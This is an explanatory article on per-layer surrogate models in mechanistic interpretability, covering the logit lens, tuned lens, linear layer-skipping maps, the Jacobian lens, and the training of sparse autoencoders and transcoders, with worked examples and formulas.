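# Per-layer surrogate models for interpreting transformer networks

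## What is a per-layer surrogate, and what does it stand in for?

A per-layer surrogate is a simple or sparse model that researchers train to stand in for one layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, so that people can read what the layer does. Surrogates are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Anyone with a network's weights can print every number a layer computes, but those numbers mostly aren't in units that mean something by themselves. Researchers accept some loss of accuracy in a surrogate in the hope that its units will be meaningful.

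### What a transformer layer computes

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual picture, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each token has one running vector, its residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

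A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own, without looking at other tokens. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates as follows, where $x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)}$ is the residual stream of token $t$ on entering layer $l$:

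$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\; x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum in the first line runs over attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head compares the current token's vector with the vectors at every position up to and including its own, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds a linearly transformed weighted average of those vectors. Some models, such as the Pythia family, feed the same input to both parts, which changes the second line slightly.

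The MLP is a sum over neurons. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it, with biases left out,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} g\left(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u\right) w^{\text{out}}_u .$$

Neuron $u$ has an input vector and an output vector. The dot product of $x$ with the input vector measures how far $x$ points in that direction, and a nonlinear function $g$ turns that into the neuron's activation. The simplest choice of $g$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron then adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the activation.

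Both equations leave out normalisation. Most current models rescale the vector before it enters each part. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. The divisor depends on the vector, so normalisation isn't quite linear. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

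### Why single neurons are hard to read

Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. There was some reason to expect more success, since MLP neurons were the obvious candidates for units inside a transformer that mean something individually. The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons natural axes. Unlike the neurons, the residual stream can be rotated, along with the matrices that touch it, without changing what the network does.

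Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a measured case from a testbed that compares a student network's neurons with those of a teacher. One student neuron combined four unrelated teacher neurons, which handled body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

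The standard explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed it happening in small networks trained on artificial data. It is plausible in large transformers too. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, too many for each neuron to have its own.

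A worked example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, shows how sharing can work at all. Take two features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1, and store them in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. To read them back, take $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. This is exact unless both are active together, in which case $h = 0$ and both look absent. If each is active independently with probability $p$, the share of a feature's variance that the readout recovers is

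$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ that is about 99%, since a collision happens once in ten thousand inputs. The best linear readout recovers half the variance, no matter how rare the features are. So sharing depends on sparsity (few features active at once) and on a nonlinear operation to remove the interference.

Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features, although their directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still letting one decoder recover each feature to a stated tolerance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also reports Cammarata's rival account,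 in which much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalisation across related patterns.

Recent work suggests that the case against neurons is weaker than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations can be about as easy to interpret as those of a trained surrogate's features, but that interpretability dropped noticeably over the neuron's full range of activation. They also looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best surrogate feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in close to none. Neurons seem to be interpretable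 at their strongest activations and for fairly broad concepts, so there is still much that a surrogate could help interpret.

### One surrogate for the network, or one for each layer

Surrogate models predate the problem of interpreting transformers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes them as interpretable models built to copy another model's behaviour, treating that model as a black box. Training a surrogate requires only the original model's inputs and outputs. For example, a bank might fit a small decision tree to an opaque credit model's decisions and then read the tree. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the original's behaviour around a single case.

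A surrogate of this kind models the whole network's input-output behaviour but not the steps in between. For a language model it would also have to be enormous, because no small tree can predict the next word of arbitrary text. With per-layer surrogates, an 18-layer network gets up to 18 separate models, each trained on the vectors that pass through its layer. Those vectors constrain the explanation of each layer. However, small errors can compound when the surrogates run one after another, and a surrogate confined to one layer may miss a feature that several layers compute jointly (cross-layer superposition).

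*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts all such explanations into one formal frame. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain activity out of the standard analysis. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and that the remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An interpretability task then has three ingredients. There is a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates. There is a distribution $\mu$ over queries $q$, which may be questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs or about what it would do if someone forced an internal value to change. And there is a discrepancy $D$, which scores the distance between two answers. Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network together with its input distribution, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for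 the true answer and $S_e(q)$ for the answer from surrogate $e$. The risk of $e$ is its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\left(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\right)\right],$$

and the best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. For a typical per-layer surrogate, $\mathcal{E}$ might be all sparse networks of a given width, $\mu$ the question "what does this layer output here?" asked over a large sample of text, and $D$ the squared distance between vectors.

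If even the best member of $\mathcal{E}$ has a high risk, the class is unsuitable. A subtler problem arises when several members tie for the lowest risk, which makes the task non-identifiable. The paper's example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ that both copy it, and an output $Y = A \text{ or } B$. One explanation keeps only $A$, another keeps only $B$, and a third keeps both. All three predict the output perfectly, and a preference for simplicity doesn't settle the choice because the two smaller explanations are equally simple. If $A$ is forced to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1 but the explanation that keeps only $B$ predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that keeps only $A$. Separating the three requires queries like these, because all three explanations agree with the network on every ordinary input.

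### Three things to train a surrogate for

**Predicting the final output.** The surrogate, usually a linear map, estimates the network's final next-token prediction directly from a layer's state, meaning the residual stream at that depth. A good fit means that a simple readout can already extract that prediction from the state. It doesn't mean that the later layers extract it that way, since the surrogate skips them.

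Readouts also need a demanding baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests linear probes, which are readouts trained to recover a chosen property, in this case whether a film review was positive. Probes on BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were statistically indistinguishable at every layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

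One kind of surrogate re-describes the network's state at a layer. It takes the vector $h$ and returns an approximation $\hat{h}$, with a small $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, built from parts that are easier to name. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features. Replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ in the network tests whether the network still behaves normally, but it doesn't explain what the layers compute. A vector from the residual stream also contains contributions from every earlier layer, so describing it doesn't separate out what the current layer added.

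A per-layer surrogate can imitate an MLP's function: it takes the MLP's input $x$ and is trained to approximate the MLP's output, keeping $\|\text{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2$ small. Per-layer transcoders, which are wide networks with few features active at once, do this. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a feature that fires on Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An analyst who can describe only the activations before and after the MLP can check whether the surname feature helped cause the later one in a particular sentence. That check doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether Polish ones always do, because the MLP's neurons are hard to interpret and their effect changes with the input. With a readable substitute for the MLP, the analyst can instead examine fixed weights that apply to every input.

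*Sparse Transformer* compared the last two targets in a setting where the true output vectors were known. Vectors from the function-imitating surrogate had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The comparison used only one controlled testbed, though the ranking held across several training variants.

Of the three, only the function-imitating surrogate stands in for something the layer does, and it usually replaces only the MLP, leaving attention unchanged. It also involves the strongest claim, because it can give the right results and still be wrong about how the layer gets them. A description of a state may be awkward to use, but it won't mislead anyone about what the state contains. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Olah, one of the field's founders, admits that he underrated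 the change from modelling representation to modelling computation.

### Same output, different workings

Suppose two teachers each alphabetize a pile of exam papers. The first takes the papers as they come and slots each into its place in a new stack. The second repeatedly searches the pile for the alphabetically first remaining paper and adds it to the end of a new stack. The finished stacks are identical. But if each teacher receives a late paper by a student named Adams when half done, the first slots it in near the front. The second picks it next, because it comes first among the remaining papers, and adds it to the end of the stack, somewhere after the Ls.

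Output fidelity is how closely the outputs of a surrogate, or of a network containing it, match the original's. The two teachers have perfect output fidelity because each one's finished stack perfectly predicts the other's. A common way to measure it is to replace the real MLP with the surrogate and see how much worse the network gets at predicting the next token. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the surrogate produces its outputs by the same steps as the original, which a test like the late paper can show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Circuit Tracing*, where they perturb the original and the surrogate-based model in the same way and compare their responses. In the risk formula, output fidelity needs only a $\mu$ made of ordinary inputs, while mechanistic faithfulness needs one that includes interventions.

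Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching the original model's outputs does not guarantee that the surrogates share its mechanism. For a fixed prompt, they add back whatever their surrogates got wrong, as a constant, so the outputs match exactly however poor the surrogates are.

Working layer by layer leaves less room for error. Olah argues in a note that if a surrogate must reproduce the network's true state at each step, it probably has to use the same method as the network. Errors are still possible, however. In the same note, Olah constructs a one-layer example in which the surrogate memorises an input that was common in its training data, although the layer it copies does not treat that input differently from others.

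## What does a linear map fitted at each layer show?

The simplest per-layer surrogates are linear maps. They take a token's residual stream at some depth and estimate either the network's final prediction or a later state of the stream, skipping the layers in between. Most date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers still use them because they need little compute.

### The logit lens

The earliest of these maps needs no fitting at all. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens takes the state $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer $\ell$ and applies the network's own last steps to it, normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is a set of logits, the scores that go into the softmax:

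$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}\left[h_\ell\right] W_U .$$

Since each layer adds its output to the stream, the network's real logits are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \geq \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U ,$$

where $F_{\ell'}$ is what layer $\ell'$ adds. The lens therefore amounts to pretending that the remaining layers add nothing.

On the 48-layer version of GPT-2, guesses from the early layers were nonsense or words of roughly the right type, but they improved with depth. They often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. After "model with 175", for example, the guess partway through was "million", which later changed to a comma.

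The architecture doesn't guarantee this. A network could rotate the vector at every layer without changing its outputs, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate the vector this way. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to keep the stream's coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones.

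The lens can also miss information that the network holds. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The network had kept enough information to copy the word, but the lens showed little sign of it at the position where the word was to be predicted. To allow for such gaps, *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) applies the logit lens to the 28-layer model Qwen3-0.6B but excludes the first nine layers from its statistics as unreliable.

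### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed on several model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often the input token. It also systematically gave some words more probability than the network's final layer did. They measured this bias by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

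They traced the trouble to two causes. The later layers' contributions don't average out to zero, so dropping them shifts the result, and the way the stream represents things drifts with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both with a constant vector $b_\ell$ and a matrix $A_\ell$ at each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training minimises the average KL divergence between the network's final prediction and the lens's prediction,

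$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\right)\right].$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the network's own output rather than the word that came next, so it gains nothing by learning facts about language not captured by the network. Fitting a full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across models of up to 20 billion parameters and had much less bias.

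Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the network. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Removing a direction meant fixing the state's coordinate along it at its average value. They then removed each direction from the network's own state and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the network had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the network. This is better evidence than a good fit because it involves interventions, but it compares only how much each direction matters. A further test on Pythia 160M compared how the two outputs changed, and the changes matched less well at earlier layers.

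### Skipping layers with a matrix

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, aimed at the later state itself instead of the prediction. For any two layers $\ell < \ell'$, they fitted a matrix by ordinary linear regression:

$$A_{\ell',\ell} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \left\|A\, h_s^{\ell} - h_s^{\ell'}\right\|^2 .$$

The fit uses 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random token position from each. In the 48-layer GPT-2, mapping a state straight to the final layer produced the network's own top token over 20 percentage points more often, up to layer 44, than leaving the state unchanged, as the logit lens does. Even in early layers, the mapped state produced the same top token as the network 28% to 45% of the time.

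They then tested which part of a layer can best be replaced by a linear map. On a 24-layer GPT-2, they fitted one matrix from each attention block's input to its output, and did the same for the MLPs and for normalisation. They replaced one type of part in every layer after a chosen depth and left the other parts unchanged. Replacing attention did the least harm. This is surprising because the linear map processes each token separately, so no information can move between tokens after that depth.

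They tentatively suggest that attention has usually gathered the necessary information by the early layers. Another explanation they offer is that when the MLPs or normalisation are made linear, the remaining attention gets distorted inputs, and the errors build up over several layers. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that attention is the most linear part of a layer. An average over random Wikipedia positions could also hide the less common tokens that depend on late attention, as the copied "plasma" may have.

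### Why neighbouring layers look almost perfectly linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a linearity score of 0.99 between consecutive layers in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. To compute it, collect the states before and after a layer in two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token. Subtract the average row from each matrix, then divide each by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The score is

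$$1 - \min_A \left\|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\right\|^2 ,$$

which is the share of the variance in the later state that the best linear map recovers.

A layer can score as almost perfectly linear even if its own contribution is entirely nonlinear. Its output $Y = X + F(X)$ includes its input $X$, so a map that just copies $X$ predicts most of $Y$. Suppose that the contribution $F(X)$ is a tenth as large as $X$ and that no linear map can predict any of it. The unexplained share of the variance is then $0.01/1.01$, so the score is still 0.99.

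Real layers resemble this example to some extent. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's contribution was small compared with the stream, and that linearity fell significantly when they subtracted the earlier state to score the contribution alone. In OPT-1.3B, some layers had very large errors on a few tokens, which could be where nonlinearity matters most. Removing some of the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, did little harm to performance, so some layers seem dispensable on average. But the 0.99 linearity score mostly measures how much of the stream passes through a layer unchanged, so a surrogate meant to explain the layer has to fit $F(X)$ alone.

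### A linear model of how a push travels through the layers

It is hard for a single linear map to work for all text. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (March 2026) used a linear model for a narrower task, describing how a small change to one prompt's state spreads through the remaining layers.

They begin with the residual stream $x_\ell$ of the prompt's last token and hold the vectors of all other tokens fixed. In GPT-2 this costs nothing, because earlier tokens can't see later ones. Each layer then becomes a function from $x_\ell$ to $x_{\ell+1}$. Its Jacobian $A_\ell(p)$, the matrix of its slopes at the state that prompt $p$ produces, gives the effect of a small change. They next choose a concept, such as toxicity, and take $v_\ell$ to be the direction from the average state on non-toxic prompts to the average on toxic ones.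 If $\delta x_\ell$ is a change already under way and $u_\ell$ is the size of a new push along $v_\ell$, then

$$\delta x_{\ell+1} \approx A_\ell(p)\left(\delta x_\ell + v_\ell u_\ell\right).$$

These matrices are large: GPT-2-large has 1,280 dimensions. To shrink them, the method keeps only 32 directions per layer, the columns of a matrix $P_\ell$. The first is $v_\ell$ itself. The other 31 are directions into which the layers, on average over 128 prompts, carry pushes made earlier. The reduced surrogate uses

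$$\bar A_\ell = P_{\ell+1}^\top A_\ell(p)\, P_\ell, \qquad \bar B_\ell = P_{\ell+1}^\top A_\ell(p)\, v_\ell .$$

Multiplying these small matrices from layer $k$ to the last layer $L$ predicts how far a unit push at layer $k$ moves the final state along the concept direction:

$$g_k \approx v_L^\top P_L\; \bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_{k+1}\, \bar B_k .$$

The values of $g_k$ for all layers form the sensitivity profile, which shows at which layers a push has the most effect. Nettasinghe and Joseph checked this profile on ten classification tasks by adding and subtracting a small push at each layer of the full network, on prompts they had not used to build the surrogate. On every task they displayed for GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99 or 1.00.

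| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The surrogate is accurate, and it also helps in choosing how to spread a push over several layers. Pushes spread this way took less total energy (the sum of the squared pushes) to reach a given effect in the full network. Pushing equally at every layer often took two to five times as much.

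These correlations compare the shapes of two curves and ignore their scale. Some profiles rise almost steadily with depth, so any rising curve would have a high rank correlation with them, but others have plateaus or dips that are harder to match. The trend with size comes from three models in one old family. Nearly all the improvement is in the last step, and the trend doesn't hold for every individual task. Most importantly, the matrices are the network's own slopes, recomputed for each prompt. The close match shows that 32 directions are enough to follow a small push along one concept. It doesn't show that the network works linearly when the prompt changes, and Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the surrogate as "deliberately local".

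### Decodable information and used information

A regression will use anything in a state that correlates with its target, even a spare copy of some information, when later layers never use that copy. Removing directions from the state, as in the tuned-lens test, can show whether the model uses them.

A map can also run ahead of the network, by predicting from the current state what later layers have yet to work out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in the tuned lens when they compared it with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Theirs is also one matrix per layer, but they average the network's slopes instead of fitting a regression:

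$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \geq t$. A state is multiplied by $J_\ell$ and then unembedded as usual.

On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. Over six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps best on every set, and the tuned lens did worse than even the logit lens. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the network's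 next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, so among these lenses, the ones that better predicted the output were worse at showing the intermediate steps.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, distinguishes regression from a slope. Regression gives the best guess about the final state, including associated concepts that later layers will add, while a slope gives only the effect of slightly increasing something in the current state. The reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

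In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens almost entirely because of the constant $b_\ell$. This constant is the same for every input, so the improvement doesn't show what the network has done with a particular prompt.

The share of a state's variance that a map reconstructs can also be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. They split each representation into a part that 16 Jacobian-lens directions could reconstruct, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the first part put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. A regression that minimises squared error mainly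 fits the directions with the most variance, so it could fit the remainder well while missing the part that determines the answer.

The remainder still affects the model's output, however. When the model only had to continue a passage set in the past, "past" never appeared among the Jacobian lens's top readouts, but the model still chose words in the right tense. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't using it.

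None of these maps describes how a layer produces what it adds, and for an MLP a linear map often can't. Take a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. It is active only when both are 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit with a constant is $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{4}$. This fit recovers two thirds of the variance, but it treats $a$ and $b$ as separate contributions and misses the interaction between them. A surrogate needs nonlinear units to capture that interaction, and sparse surrogates of MLPs have them.

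## How is a sparse surrogate of one MLP trained?

A single nonlinear unit with an input vector of $(1, 1)$ and a bias of $-1$ can copy a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which no linear map can do. A sparse surrogate consists of thousands of such units, called features, and training pushes each feature to be active on few tokens.

The neurons in current models are usually more complicated. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, as Shabalin and Piotrowski describe, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

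$$a_i = g\left(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x\right)\left(w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x\right).$$

The output of a neuron in the original MLP can be positive or negative and is rarely exactly zero. A surrogate's feature uses only one linear projection of the input, and its value is either zero or positive. The surrogate makes up for its simpler units by having many more of them.

### The same parts with different targets

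The SAE and the per-layer transcoder (PLT) have the same parts. An encoder computes a score for each feature, using one vector and one bias per feature. An activation function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, giving the feature activations $f$. A decoder has another vector for each feature and adds these vectors up, each scaled by its feature's activation.

| | SAE | Per-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
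| Input | a vector $x$ from the network | the MLP's input $x$ |
| Activations | $f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Output | $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Loss | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f)$ | $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f)$ |

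The only difference is the target in the loss. $S(f)$ is a penalty on activity and $\lambda$ is its weight. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders use ReLU for $\sigma$ and the L1 norm, the sum of all the activations, for $S(f)$.

Suppose an MLP receives $(2, 1)$ and returns $(0.6, 0.9)$. A transcoder with three features has encoder vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, with biases $-1$, $-1.5$ and $0$. The dot products are 2, 1 and $-1$, so the scores are 1, $-0.5$ and $-1$, and ReLU turns them into activations of 1, 0 and 0. Only the first feature is active, so if its decoder vector is $(0.5, 1)$ and the decoder bias is zero, the transcoder returns $(0.5, 1)$. Each coordinate is off by 0.1, so the squared error is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.1, for a loss of 0.12. Training repeats this for many inputs and adjusts the transcoder's weights to lower the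 average loss, while the MLP stays fixed.

The L1 penalty distorts the fit slightly. With this decoder vector, an activation of 0.96 would give the smallest squared error, but the penalty lowers the best activation to 0.92 because smaller activations are penalised less. A transcoder can also halve a feature's penalty without changing the output, by halving the feature's activation and doubling its decoder vector. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prevent this by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before penalising it.

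### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

ReLU sets only negative scores to zero, so a ReLU transcoder needs the penalty to make it sparse. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores for each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature and sets scores below it to zero, leaving higher scores unchanged.

Here is what each function does to the three features from the example, on the original input and two others:

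| Input | Scores | ReLU | TopK, $K = 1$ | JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | $1, -0.5, -1$ | $1, 0, 0$ | $1, 0, 0$ | $1, 0, 0$ |
| $(3, 2)$ | $2, 0.5, -1$ | $2, 0.5, 0$ | $2, 0, 0$ | $2, 0.5, 0$ |
| $(1.3, 1)$ | $0.3, -0.5, -0.3$ | $0.3, 0, 0$ | $0.3, 0, 0$ | $0, 0, 0$ |

TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, however much there is to describe. On $(3, 2)$ it discards a second feature that may matter, and on $(1.3, 1)$ it keeps a weak activation that may be noise. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of features over a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens.

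JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary too, and it allows training to penalize that number directly. In the worked example one feature is active, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ this penalty would also add 0.1. Unlike the L1 penalty, it wouldn't shrink the activation from 0.96 to 0.92, because the penalty for an active feature is the same at any strength.

The difficulty with a count is that gradient descent needs slopes. Raising a threshold very slightly usually changes no feature from on to off, so the slope of the count is zero almost everywhere. McDougall and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a made-up slope for features whose scores fall within a narrow band around their threshold. They also aim for a chosen number of active features, $L^\star$, by penalising the squared distance from it. For a transcoder, their loss is

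$$\left\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \frac{2}{L^\star}\left(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star\right)^2 ,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A second penalty discourages features that are active too often. In their SAEs of the residual stream, an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

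Shabalin and Piotrowski use a smoother approximation to the count in their JumpReLU transcoders. Each feature contributes $\tanh(4 f_j \lVert d_j \rVert)$, where $d_j$ is its decoder vector. This function rises steeply from zero and levels off near 1, so the penalty for a strong activation is barely larger than for a moderate one.

The choice between these functions seems to matter less than how well they are tuned. In their part of a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues found all three reasonable. For per-layer transcoders, TopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. ReLU and JumpReLU needed more careful tuning because the penalty weight, penalty shape and learning rate all interact, whereas TopK lets the trainer choose the sparsity directly.

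### What a training run involves

To get training data, researchers run the original network on a large sample of text and record each MLP's input and output for every token. McDougall and colleagues take the input just after normalisation, so the transcoder doesn't have to reproduce that step. They rescale the vectors to a standard size because sizes differ greatly between layers. They also raise the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski use a similar warm-up in their TopK runs, lowering $K$ from 256 to 32.

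According to the joint review, the recordings for one billion tokens take up more than 130 terabytes across all 16 layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Most groups can instead use a smaller buffer and refill it during training. Trainers normally shuffle the tokens because neighbouring ones come from the same text, but leaving out the shuffling made training less stable without much effect on the final result.

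A common problem is dead features, which are never active. Small changes to a dead feature's weights don't affect the transcoder's output, so the squared error provides no gradient for updating them. Some trainers restart dead features with new random weights, and others add a loss term that raises their scores towards the threshold. According to the joint review, such a term can also keep useless features active.

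The number of features in a published transcoder can be misleading, because some of them may rarely or never activate. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested one layer in each of several published sets and counted the features that were active at least once on a sample of web text. They found that 63% to 81% of features were active in the Gemma 3 transcoders, compared with 85% to 99% in the Qwen 3 transcoders.

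They also tried starting the encoder vectors at the input directions of the MLP's own neurons, with some noise added, instead of at random. Training then reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead features. In a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders can thus fit about equally well with very different features, and many features also change between runs that differ only in their random starting weights. The loss measures how well the features together describe the MLP's outputs, which leaves a lot of freedom in what the individual features are.

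### A linear path beside the features

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and sparse features are an awkward way to reproduce it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which has a second route from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input and carries no sparsity penalty. In the worked example, a matrix with 0.05 and $-0.1$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would turn $(2, 1)$ into $(0.1, -0.1)$. Adding this to the transcoder's output, $(0.5, 1)$, gives the true output, $(0.6, 0.9)$. But the matrix also changes the output for other inputs, so training would produce it only if it lowered the average loss.

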